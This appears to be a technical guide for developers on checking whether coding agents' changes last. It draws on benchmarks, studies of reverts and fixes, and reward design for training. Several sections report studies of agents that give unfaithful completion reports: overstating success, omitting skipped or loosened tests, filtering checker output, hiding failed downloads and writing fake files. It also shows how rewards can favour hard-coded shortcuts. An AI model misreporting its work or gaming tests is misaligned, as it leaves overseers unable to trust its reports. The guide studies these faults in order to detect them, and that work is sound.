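| Agent code that already does part of the next task | Removed if it passes any of the issue's tests | Kept unless it passes all of them |
| Where the next task falls | In functions that the agent has just written | In a file changed by an earlier developer patch in 61% of cases |
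| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Languages | Ten | Python |
| Comparison code | The original functions | The developers' preceding patches |

The difference in tests is probably the most important. A test that clicked the disabled menu option would have exposed the fault before the follow-on task began. SWE-Maintain's tests check the behaviour specified in each earlier request, so code that passes them is less likely to contain such a fault.

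CodeThread's filter may also make agent code look worse by removing versions that give the next task a head start. In SWE-Maintain, cases where agents succeeded only when they started from their own code were more likely if their earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed. This also makes the overlap between CodeThread's two steps a less likely explanation for its result. Newer models may write code that is easier to extend, but neither study tested this.

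Repeating CodeThread with extra tests for every function the agent rebuilt could largely settle the question. Somebody who hadn't seen the follow-on issue would write the tests from each function's description. Researchers would then compare the added difficulty of building on all the agent versions with that of building on only those that also passed the extra tests. If the added difficulty disappeared in the second group, undetected faults would be the likely cause, and better tests would be the remedy. If it remained, something about the code itself would be making it harder to build on.

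The experiment should run each task several times from each version and keep agent versions that already do part of the next task. It also needs a version written by another developer who hasn't seen the original functions. The original code has an advantage because the follow-on tests were written for a project that contained it, so even a good human rewrite might do worse than the original.

### Longer sequences

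Two other benchmarks test agents on longer sequences of changes, but neither repeats the later tasks starting from developers' code. So they can measure how often long sequences fail, but not how much of the failure is due to the agent's earlier code.

In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give agents an old version of a project and ask them to reproduce the behaviour of a later one. The two versions are on average 233 days and 71 saved changes apart. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent edits the code, and the benchmark runs the tests again. The paper covers 100 tasks, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a published release of the benchmark with 226.

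Most of the 20 models completed fewer than 25% of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had previously passed. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, exceeded 50%. The agents were told not to run tests themselves, so regressions may be less common in normal use, where an agent can find and fix what it has broken.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build programs from scratch and extend them in three to eight stages. In one of the 36 problems, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code. Later stages add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. The agent sees each new specification but never the tests.

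An agent solves a stage only if its program passes the tests for that stage and all earlier stages. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, solving 14.8% of the 196 stages. No model solved every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests in 28.1% of stages, but in nearly half of those stages its program failed an older test. As in SWE-Maintain, the program may never have passed some of the older tests.

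The programs also became harder to follow as they grew. Orlanski and colleagues measured this with "structural erosion". They first give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program is five functions, each with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines, they have a combined mass of 100, and erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

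Average erosion was 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in 473 open-source projects. It rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the projects. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but that comparison is rough because an agent's step adds a whole feature, while a developer's saved change may alter only a few lines. Asking agents to avoid wordy or over-engineered code lowered erosion from the start but usually didn't stop it from rising. The request also slightly reduced the average share of stages the agents solved.

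Erosion was a poor predictor of failure. Its correlation with the share of tests passed at the next stage was practically zero (−0.018). Its correlation with the cost of the next stage was 0.167, compared with 0.502 for program length. Both paired studies also found that the complexity of an agent's earlier code didn't predict whether that code would make the next task fail. A reviewer who wants to know whether the next edit will work should therefore test it instead of relying on a complexity score.

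### Trying the next change before acceptance

Everyone should rerun the earlier tests. Trying the next change takes more time, so it makes sense mainly for work that must last and would be hard to repair.

1. Restore any tests that the agent skipped or loosened, then run every test the project has, including those written for earlier requests. Keep these tests in continuous integration.
2. Repair any failures before building on the work. An agent given a new task will seldom repair an old fault unless somebody asks.
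3. Choose one or two changes that users are likely to request and that involve the agent's code. The list of open requests and the project's change history are good places to look. For the sales report, one trial could add the second reseller and another could group revenue by region.
4. Write the tests for each trial first. Then give the request to an agent in a new session, working on a copy of the project.
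5. Run the new tests and all the earlier ones. Read the change as well, in case the agent has copied a shortcut, as it did with the disabled menu option.
6. If the trial fails, repeat it several times. Then try the same request on a different version of the earlier work, such as a quick rewrite by a developer. If the trial usually succeeds there and usually fails on the agent's version, send the agent's work back for repair.

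Both paired studies and both longer benchmarks used only agents to make the later changes. But *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made 87.7% of the later saved changes to agents' code. A long, tangled function that an agent can edit easily may still slow a person down or lead them to make a mistake. If people will maintain the project, one of them should attempt at least one of the trial changes by hand.

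## Checking what the agent says it did

A coding agent usually ends a job with a completion report, a message in which it tells the user what it did and what works. If the agent discloses a workaround there, the user can accept it as a temporary fix on the conditions set out earlier, schedule a proper repair, or refuse the work. Otherwise, the user has to find the workaround by reading or testing the change, or learns about it when it fails.

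In the sales-report example, one sentence would have been enough: "The program now replaces any other date it can't read with today's date." A developer who read that could have worked out what would happen to the reseller's next order.

### Omission, overstated certainty and false claims

A completion report can mislead in three ways, and the user has to look for each of them differently.

| Problem | Example from the sales report | How to find it |
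|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agent doesn't mention that it skipped a test | Read the change, or ask the agent |
| Overstated certainty | "The report now handles the reseller's dates", after trying one order | Ask which orders the agent tried |
| False claim | "I ran every test", although it skipped the replay of old orders | Compare the claim with the record of commands and results |

False claims are the easiest to check because a reviewer can compare them with the record, and omissions are the hardest because the report contains no sentence to check. "All tests pass" can be literally true and still mislead if the agent skipped a test.

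### What completion reports leave out

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a supervisor could learn from agents' reports alone. They had agents work through 37 SWE-bench tasks in four steps: investigate the issue, repair it, run the tests, and assess the remaining risk. After each step, a language model used the full record of the work, including the agent's reasoning, commands and command output, to write questions about matters such as failures, progress, risks and decisions.

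The same model then answered the 4,799 questions from different material, starting fresh each time. Partly correct answers earned half credit. The agents also answered the questions themselves, in a copy of the session that still contained their working record.

| Who answered, and from what | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reader with the user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Reader with everything the terminal had displayed | 73.6% |
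| Reader with the full record | 92.7% |
| The agent, when asked | 93.6% |

The gap was nearly as large when the work succeeded. At the end of the 30 tasks where the final repair passed the hidden tests, the reader scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record, a gap of 34.8 percentage points.

One missing fact was a warning of a brittle success. While working on Django, an agent noticed that its change could cause a server error on sites with certain custom user accounts. The error could occur when somebody changed a password and then opened the site on another device, where Django should have logged them out. The agent's reports didn't convey this condition, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to test it.

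Often the agent mentions something but gives too little detail. Two people examined 195 facts that the reader had failed to recover from the reports. One attributed 55% of the lost information to facts the agent had mentioned without enough detail and 42% to facts it hadn't mentioned at all. The other put these shares at 59% and 34%. Adding a bare mention of a fact did not measurably change the reader's score. Adding evidence raised the score by about 19 points more than a mention did, although Xu and colleagues used the correct answers to select that evidence. In the sales report example, "tidied up a slow test" is a bare mention. The developer needs to know that the agent skipped the replay of February's orders and that no other test now covers them.

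Many of the 4,799 questions could have been about details that no supervisor needs. To check, Xu and colleagues had two language models judge whether each of 200 questions mattered to a supervisor's decisions. The gap was still 36.1 points on the 125 questions that both models considered relevant. The 37 tasks were all in Python and weren't a random sample, and hard tasks were underrepresented.

### Asking before the session ends

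Since the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, asking is a cheap way to recover what a report leaves out. The questions need to be specific, though. The fourth step had already told the agents to assess the remaining risk, and the 34.8-point gap remained after they had done so. The questions in the experiment came from a model that had read the full record, whereas a real supervisor has to think of them unaided. A standard list helps:

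1. Which tests, warnings or other checks did you skip, delete or loosen?
2. What did you try that failed, and what did you do instead?
3. Which fixed values or default values did you add, and when will the program use them?
4. Which ordinary inputs or events could make this fail?
5. What did you change outside the repository?
6. Which of your claims have you not tested?

For the sales report, the first and third questions cover all three shortcuts. The user should ask before closing the session, because a new session may have only the files and the earlier reports to work from. The user may also want to ask for the command or output behind any answer that matters. Even with the full record, the agents lost about 6% of the available marks.

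### Unsupported claims in real sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied the claims agents do make. They used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public repositories. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't support all of it.

They started with cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. They could classify 339 of these claims, some of which fit more than one category.

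| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent called a new release healthy on the basis of a check of the old one |

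These shares describe problems that users noticed, so errors that are hard to notice are probably underrepresented.

Seventy-one of the overstated successes involved a condition that the work didn't handle, and these come closest to brittle successes. In one, an agent had to give database tables the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But its code stopped before adding the indexes if a table already had a key made of several columns.

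In another 56 claims, agents treated a limited check as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool, and tested it only with a mock client that stood in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent then told the user that it should start normally and would not hang, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. The test was real, and Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the 19-millisecond start with the mock client, then adding that startup in OpenCode itself still needed checking.

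To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues annotated 435 other reports, each from a different session. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The developers had opted in to having these sessions logged, so rates may differ for other developers and for private projects.

The 37% includes small errors as well as serious ones. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 reviewed about 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat and others from private use, for severe cases, meaning those with serious consequences, such as an untested change going live, or flagrant conduct, such as inventing test results. It found severe overstatement in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe evasion of tests or reviews in 1.9%. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user's sessions, and many sessions had no review for an agent to evade.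 Different models worked on different tasks, so the results can't be used to rank them. Claude may also have missed omissions, which are harder to detect than false statements because finding them requires checking the whole session.

### Checking a report against its record

Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions. They compared it with the same model given the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Two rates describe the results. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that a method finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. They combine into a single score:

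F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 for unfaithful claims | Average F1 for both types of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 86.98% | 90.93% | 88.91% | 93.06% |
| Simple question | 59.71% | 78.75% | 67.92% | 80.42% |

The average is higher because faithful claims are easier to classify. FaithDetector missed about 13% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 40% for the simple question. In one case, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. FaithDetector found that the user had to press a "Load more" button, but the simple question missed this. FaithDetector also raised some false alarms. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a file, although the installation normally creates that file. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors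 with the detector and recommend using the detector to support a reviewer.

A reviewer can do the same check by hand for the claims that affect the decision. The reviewer should ask for the full output of any check the agent ran, because agents sometimes filter it. One agent reported "All clean" after keeping only the line of a code checker's output that showed 236 files examined and no fixes made. The same line can appear when the checker has found errors. The reviewer should also confirm that the evidence belongs to the version under review. Another agent said its fix was already in a pull request, but that pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix.

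### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

Agents' admissions of partial failure may deserve more trust than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built or improved other AI agents to meet written requirements. The researchers compared the coding agents' final reports with their own records. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve existing ones. All nine claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

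Nine cases are too few for a precise comparison, and a report can mention one failure and omit another. Still, a reviewer with limited time should start with the unqualified claims of success.

An accurate report doesn't mean the work will last. In 11 of the runs that created a new agent, the new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 at the end of development on the two examples the coding agent could see, but those runs averaged only 9.9 on held-out cases. The coding agent could truthfully have reported success on both examples and still have given the customer an agent that mostly failed.

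Wang and colleagues examined 33 attempts to add features to existing agents and found that the modified agents reported false outcomes of their own work in 13 of them. One was a documentation tool that left four of its five required types of output empty in every held-out case but still reported the run as complete. A user would need to check such a tool's output after every run, because it reports completion even when output is missing.

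### When the agent's tools fail

An agent may also hide a failure that it could easily report. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 simple tasks involving files and downloads, each with a missing or disabled tool or wrong information. The study counted a response as honest if the agent disclosed the problem or gave some sign that it had made up the content.

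When the agents couldn't open a file, they didn't disclose this in 62.5% of cases on average. When they had no download tool, they hid the failed download in 72% of cases, and in 22% they also wrote a fake file in its place. The tasks weren't coding tasks, and developers have since released newer models.

Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems reduced concealment but didn't eliminate it. Among three models that often concealed failures, the rates fell from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%. Removing requirements about the format of the answer, such as a demand for one item from a list, also reduced concealment, from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model. Guo and colleagues suggest that a strict format pressures an agent to supply an answer even when it has none. A report template could have the same effect, so every field should allow answers such as "failed" and "not tested".

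### Developers' own measurements

AI developers publish some honesty results in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. Digital Applied (2026), a company that writes about AI tools, reports one such result from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By Anthropic's own measurements, the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

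The difference is large, but Digital Applied doesn't explain what counted as dishonest or how Anthropic chose the tasks. So readers can't compare the 4.6% with the 37% that Yang and colleagues found, or use it to estimate how often a user will meet an undisclosed workaround.

Guo and colleagues describe similar work at OpenAI. The company has tested models with sabotaged tools and impossible instructions, and its system card for GPT-5 describes measures against deception. In Guo and colleagues' own tests, GPT-5 always disclosed that a file didn't exist online, but it hid a failed download in 72.5% of cases when the download tool was missing. A good result in one situation may not hold in another that looks similar, so users should check how closely a developer's test resembles their own work.

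### A template for the completion report

Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent name the version it checked, the conditions of the check, the evidence and whatever remains unverified. For work that has to last, the report should also cover workarounds and settings. The user can put these five fields in the original request:

- Claims and evidence. For each claim, name the version and the command or result that supports it.
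- Conditions exercised. List the inputs, machines and situations that the agent tried.
- Conditions untested. Name the ordinary ones that might matter, and state what would probably happen.
- Workarounds. Include special cases, default values and skipped tests, each with its effect and a removal date.
- Settings changed. Give the old and new values, and state whether the new value is in the repository, to prevent configuration drift.

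A poor completion report for the sales-report job might read:

> I fixed the date problem, made the program more robust against bad dates and tidied up a slow test. All tests pass. The report will now run reliably every night.

A good report on exactly the same code would look like this (the number of tests and the dates of the work are invented):

| Field | The agent's entry |
|---|---|
| Claims and evidence | The report finishes on the orders of 16 March and gives the right revenue for order 10482. On the delivered version, 41 tests pass and 1 is skipped. |
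| Conditions exercised | One run on the current machine, with one order from the new reseller. |
| Conditions untested | Other orders from the reseller, which will probably get the wrong date. A fresh machine. |
| Workarounds | The date of order 10482 is fixed in the code. Any other unreadable date becomes today's date, which can put revenue under the wrong day without an error. I skipped the replay of February's orders because it is slow. I propose removing all three by 20 March. |
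| Settings changed | None. |

The agent could have written the second report without doing any more work. That same evening, the developer could have used it to reject the substitution of today's date and ask for either a stopgap that lists the unreadable orders or a proper date reader. The developer should still check the report's entries, including "None", by reading the change and comparing the settings.

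### The cost of longer reports

More disclosure usually means more to read. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding summaries to agents' existing reports, which had a median length of about 8,500 characters. A targeted summary focuses on the kinds of information that earlier reports often did not convey.

| Addition to the report | Median length of addition | Reader's average score |
|---|---|---|
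| None | None | 51.2% |
| Ordinary summary | 1,573 characters | 51.8% |
| Short targeted summary | 1,461 characters | 56.4% |
| Structured summary | 3,184 characters | 59.7% |
| Full targeted summary | 5,694 characters | 68.6% |

The ordinary summary added text but almost no information. The full targeted summary helped most, but at roughly 950 words it would take about four minutes to read. That is little time to spend on a payment system, but probably too much for a script that tidies one file. The two targeted summaries were scored on slightly fewer cases, so small differences between rows mean little.

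Better writing can also help without making a report longer. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues gave a model the full record and had it rewrite reports at about their original length. The reader's score rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. Rewrites that targeted commonly missing information scored about the same, at 75.7%. The experiment tested only rewrites of finished reports, so an agent writing its own report might not achieve the same gain.

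To save reading time, the agent can list workarounds and untested conditions first, since the user has to decide about those, and link to the full test output. A report on a one-off job may need only the workarounds and untested conditions.

Agents can also hedge too much. One agent claimed to have added a tooltip (a small pop-up explanation) in seven places, but had missed one chart button. Yang and colleagues point out that the right correction is to keep the accurate part of the claim and flag the missed button. Withdrawing the whole claim would have avoided the error but left the user to find out which places were finished.

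### Disclosure in place of repair

An agent that discloses a shortcut may treat the disclosure as permission to keep the shortcut. Users can encourage this by accepting every workaround that comes with a clear explanation. Each report then looks honest, but special cases and skipped tests keep accumulating.

For each disclosed workaround, the user should ask how long a proper repair would take. If the agent added a special line for order 10482, making the date reader accept the reseller's format instead might take it a few minutes, little more than it took to describe the workaround. In that case, the user should send the work back. If the repair would take days, the conditions for a temporary fix apply, and the user should record the removal date outside the completion report, because the report may never be opened again.

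## Following accepted changes after they are merged

Even an accurate completion report describes the work only as it stood when the agent finished. To learn whether the work lasts, a team has to record what happens after it merges the change into the project's main version. These records also reveal conditions that the team should have tested.

### Four things to record

Whoever accepts an agent's change should label it with the agent's name and version, because this is hard to reconstruct later. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found in *Who Finishes the Job?* that fewer than 2% of the saved changes by OpenAI Codex carried any marker of their origin. Once the change is labelled, the team can record four kinds of event against the label.

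| Record | What counts | Example from the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Revert | Somebody undoes the change | A developer restores the old date code |
| Follow-up fix | A later change corrects something that this one did | A developer replaces the special line for order 10482 with a proper date reader |
| Incident | Somebody traces a failure in use to the change | March sales appear in April |
| Overdue temporary measure | A workaround outlives its removal date | The skipped test should have returned on 20 March and is still off in May |

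Suppose the sales team notices the wrong April figures in mid-May and a developer writes a proper date reader. The team would record an incident and a follow-up fix, but no revert. Anyone who counted only reverts would treat the agent's repair as a success.

A later edit to the same code isn't always a fix. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* examined 20 cases in which the agent Devin had edited its own merged code, and in 14 of them Devin was continuing the original task or a series of similar tasks. A record of later edits should therefore include the reason for each one.

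To trace an incident, a developer can use `git blame`, which shows the last change to each line. According to earlier research cited in the same paper, the command identifies the change that introduced the code only 75% to 91% of the time, so the developer should confirm the result by running the version from just before the suspected change. If the failure disappears, that change probably caused it.

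### How long to watch

The watch should last long enough for each condition on the team's list to occur at least once. If the retailer accepts the sales-report repair on 16 March 2026, a 90-day watch ends on 14 June, so it covers three month ends and the spring clock change but not the December rush or the next leap day, in 2028. A 90-day watch that starts on a random date has about a one-in-four chance of including a given yearly event.

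Changes in libraries can take even longer to cause trouble. At the rate estimated earlier for Docker builds, about 1.4% a month, only about 4% would stop working in the first 90 days.

Many faults appear early. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that about half of the merged changes that needed a fix within 30 days got one in the first week. It therefore makes sense to watch closely for a month, then keep a simple record for as long as the work is in use. The team should simulate conditions it can't wait for, such as the December rush, before accepting the work.

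Long follow-up periods make agents harder to compare, because only older changes have been in use for long enough. When *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* kept only changes with at least eight months of follow-up, it excluded 61.7% of Devin's lines. The estimated rate at which developers modified Devin's lines then went from 10% below the rate for human-written lines to 70% above it. The estimate shifted because of which changes remained, not because of the extra months. A team that compares agents should use changes merged in the same period and follow them for the same length of time.

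### Reverts within 90 days

The largest study of reverts, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), covers 37,623 pull requests, of which five agents opened 33,596 and people opened 4,027. For each merged change, Kraishan took the file it altered most and searched the next 90 days of edits to that file for messages that looked like reverts.

| Author | Merged changes | Share reverted | Odds of a revert relative to humans (95% interval) |
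|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | about 3,000 | 11.5% | 1 |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |

The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code are statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Kraishan concludes that "the feared debt has not materialized" on the study's measures within its 90-day window.

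The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the results describe agents that developers have since replaced. All the projects had more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. Users chose which agent to give each task, so an agent's low revert rate may reflect easy tasks.

Searching commit messages misses cases where a developer rewrites bad code without saying so, as in the sales-report example. It may also count too many reverts, because a revert on a busy file can undo somebody else's change, and the paper describes no check for this. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a similar problem with fixes. Within 30 days, 1,032 merged agent changes were followed by a fix that touched one of the same files, but only 203 had a fix that corrected the change itself.

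The comparison with humans is also imperfect because the human and agent changes came from different mixes of projects. All the human changes came from 810 projects that also used agents, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent changes came from those projects. Some of the differences between agents and humans may therefore reflect how readily each project reverts changes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* didn't repeat the revert analysis, but it applied another of Kraishan's measures, the number of follow-up edits relative to a change's size, to its own data. No agent differed significantly from humans on that measure once the analysis accounted for the project.

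A single team will struggle to rank agents by its own revert rates. If it reverts 6 of an agent's 50 changes, the 95% confidence interval for that agent's revert rate is 5.6% to 23.8%, which includes the rates for both Codex and Devin.

### Follow-up fixes and more recent data

Studies of fixes give a less favourable picture than the revert study. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used changes from the same dataset as Kraishan, but only from projects with at least 500 stars. They looked for later fixes to the same files, then had a language model judge whether each fix corrected the earlier change. A person checked 60 of the fixes the model had accepted and found that 54 did correct the earlier change.

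Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of people's needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Codex, which had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study, had the highest rate of confirmed fixes here, at 5.5%. Projects may prefer to correct Codex's changes instead of undoing them, or the two methods may detect different events. Either way, a team that records only reverts or only fixes could reach the wrong conclusion about an agent.

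The study also suggests that the changes to watch most closely are those that took many saved edits to complete. When two changes by agents in the same project touched a similar number of files, the one that took ten times as many saved edits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

The most recent data come from *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which followed every added line in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers and agents changed or removed agent-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written ones. But the rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, was 49% higher for agent-written lines (95% interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. The difference in reverts wasn't significant.

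This result depends on how researchers classify edits as bug fixes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* applied a similar design to its own data. The corrective rate for agent code was 32% lower than for human code when the labels were based mainly on keywords, and 37% higher when they came from language models. Neither difference was statistically significant.

We still know little about 2026 agents. Xia and Miller's data run into 2026, but they combine all the agents and don't report that year separately. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* counted about 76,000 merged pull requests by Jules and 11,000 by Kiro in the first half of 2026. Neither agent is in the dataset that both this paper and Kraishan used.

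### Warnings that stay in the code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom*, first released in March 2026 and revised in October, tracks warnings from static-analysis tools, which look for suspicious code without running it. The researchers identified 302,579 AI-written changes in 6,299 projects from explicit traces in the project history, such as a bot's account name, an AI tool's email address or a line naming the tool as co-author. They ran the tools on the files before and after each change and counted a new warning only if it was on a line the change had touched.

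| Type of issue | Number introduced | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells (signs that code will be hard to maintain) | 432,748 | 89.3% |
| Correctness issues, such as undefined variables | 28,931 | 6.0% |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% |

About 9% of the changes introduced at least one issue. The most common issue, with 41,374 cases, was an error handler that catches too much. Of the 464,900 issues the researchers could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest code. The share was almost the same, 22.8%, among issues introduced more than nine months earlier.

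AI-written changes fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would have left fewer issues behind. In a manual check, about 86% of the reported issues were real.

A warning that stays in the code doesn't show that the code will fail, since an unused variable can remain for years without harming anyone. A harmful fault may drop out of the count because somebody ran into it and fixed it. In one project, Devin used a variable called `cache` that didn't exist, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed it after 42 days, and the study would count the issue as resolved. The warnings that remain may therefore be less harmful, on average, than those that developers removed.

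Some accepted changes remain in the code but could still fail under conditions worth testing. In December 2024, Devin added a web request without a time limit to a search tool, and the request was still in the latest version that the researchers checked. It works as long as the remote server answers, but may wait forever if the server doesn't. A tester can check this by connecting the tool to a server that never replies.

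*Debt Behind the AI Boom* doesn't test whether surviving warnings predict failures. A study could test this by comparing the number of later incidents in functions that contain a given warning with the number in similar functions that don't.

### Why field data can look reassuring

In controlled experiments, agents did about 5 points worse when they built on agent code, but Kraishan found no general rise in reverts. Both results can be right, because a harder follow-on task doesn't have to end in a revert. Three other explanations are plausible, but none has been tested well enough to accept.

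Reviewers may remove weak changes before they merge. Projects merged only 43% of Copilot's pull requests in Kraishan's data, and only merged changes can be reverted. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed a benchmark's tests. But Codex had the lowest revert rate even though projects merged 83% of its pull requests, the highest share for any agent. An earlier study cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests.

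Xia and Miller provide a partial test. The rate at which lines written by agents changed, relative to lines written by humans, was about 6% higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes that a project merged without review. This is only a correlation, and the rate includes harmless edits as well as fixes. The six project characteristics in their model together explained just 6% of the variation between projects.

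People may also give agents easier tasks, a possibility Kraishan raises but couldn't test. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found that code from agents working under varying degrees of developer supervision was more often in new files and test files, which developers tend to modify later. Accounting for this made little difference to the results, but the study didn't measure task difficulty.

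The third possibility is that silent failures stay in place because nobody notices them. The sales report could put revenue in the wrong month for a year without a revert, a fix or an incident. None of these studies measured how often this happens. A team can check its own work by testing 20 randomly chosen accepted changes that have no recorded problem, using recent inputs. Even if all 20 work, up to about 14% of the others could be failing, by the calculation used earlier for 20 clean runs.

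### Returning failures to the list of conditions

Each failure should lead to an update of the tests for future work.

1. Describe the condition in general terms. "Orders in the new reseller's date format" is useful, while the number of the order that failed would lead to another special case.
2. Check whether the condition was on the list. If it was, find out why the test missed the fault. If it wasn't, add it, provided that it passes the three admission tests described earlier.
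3. Write a test that reproduces the failure, and make sure it fails on the faulty version. Developers often skip this step. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' repairs to slow code, found that in most cases the tests merged with the repair also passed on the unrepaired code.
4. Look for the same weakness in other accepted work, such as another program that replaces unreadable dates with today's date.
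5. Update the weights. For this, the team also needs to record the events that the work survived.

Suppose the retailer treats its original weights for the sales report as if they came from 10 observed events, then records 10 real ones over a year. The new weights are

new weight = (10 × old weight + events of that type) / 20.

| Condition | Old weight | Events in the year (invented) | New weight |
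|---|---|---|---|
| New reseller orders that arrive a few days late | 0.50 | 2 | 0.350 |
| An unreadable date | 0.15 | 1 | 0.125 |
| The December rush | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 |
| A fresh machine | 0.10 | 2 | 0.150 |
| An update to an existing library | 0.15 | 4 | 0.275 |

With the old weights, the reader with the missing library scored 90% and the month-first reader 82%. The new weights reverse the order, with scores of 85% and 87%. The retailer should still prefer the reader with the missing library. On the earlier assumptions, the retailer would lose an average of 0.15 hours to the next event with that reader, compared with 2.5 hours with the month-first reader.

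A team can also use these records to replace the guessed failure rate in the cost rule for temporary fixes. If it has had eight workarounds in use for five months each and two have failed, the estimate is 2 failures in 40 months of use, or 5% a month. The 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 18%, so the team should check whether its decision would change anywhere in that range.

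## Training agents with rewards that rerun their work

The checks described so far catch brittle work after an agent has produced it. Companies that train agents can also make such work rarer by rewarding an agent only if its work still succeeds when a program reruns it under changed conditions.

### How a reward can teach shortcuts

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the agent attempts a task several times and the verifier scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model to do more of what it did in the attempts that scored above average. For code, the score usually comes from running tests. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends this wherever tests or a compiler are available, because running the code gives the most faithful signal.

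Suppose an agent in training attempts the sales-report repair four times. Two attempts add a special line for order 10482 and pass. The other two build a date reader; one works properly and passes, but the other has a typo and fails. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is 0.75. The two special lines score a total of 0.5 above average (0.25 each), while the two date readers score a total of 0.5 below it (0.25 − 0.75). After this round, the agent is more likely to write a special line and less likely to build a date reader.

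### What a rerun changes

A shortcut gains ground whenever it passes more often than an honest attempt. The rates in this example are invented.

| | Shortcut | General solution |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the original check | 90% | 60% |
| Survives a rerun under a changed condition, having passed | 5% | 90% |
| Average reward for passing the original check | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Average reward for passing both | 0.045 | 0.54 |

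A developer can also mix the two rewards, giving the reward for passing both a weight of w:

average reward = (1 − w) × (chance of passing the original check) + w × (chance of passing both).

The shortcut then earns 0.90 − 0.855w and the general solution earns 0.60 − 0.06w. These are equal when w = 0.30/0.795, or about 0.38, and the general solution earns more at any higher weight.

The developer can use the same figure to decide how many passing attempts to rerun. If the training program reruns a random share w of them and withholds the reward from those that fail the rerun, the average rewards are the same as in the mix. At these rates, rerunning half of the passing attempts would be enough to favour the general solution.

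A rerun helps less on tasks that the agent rarely solves honestly. If general solutions passed the original check only 5% of the time, their average reward for passing both would be 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, no higher than the shortcut's.

### Renaming the objects in a puzzle

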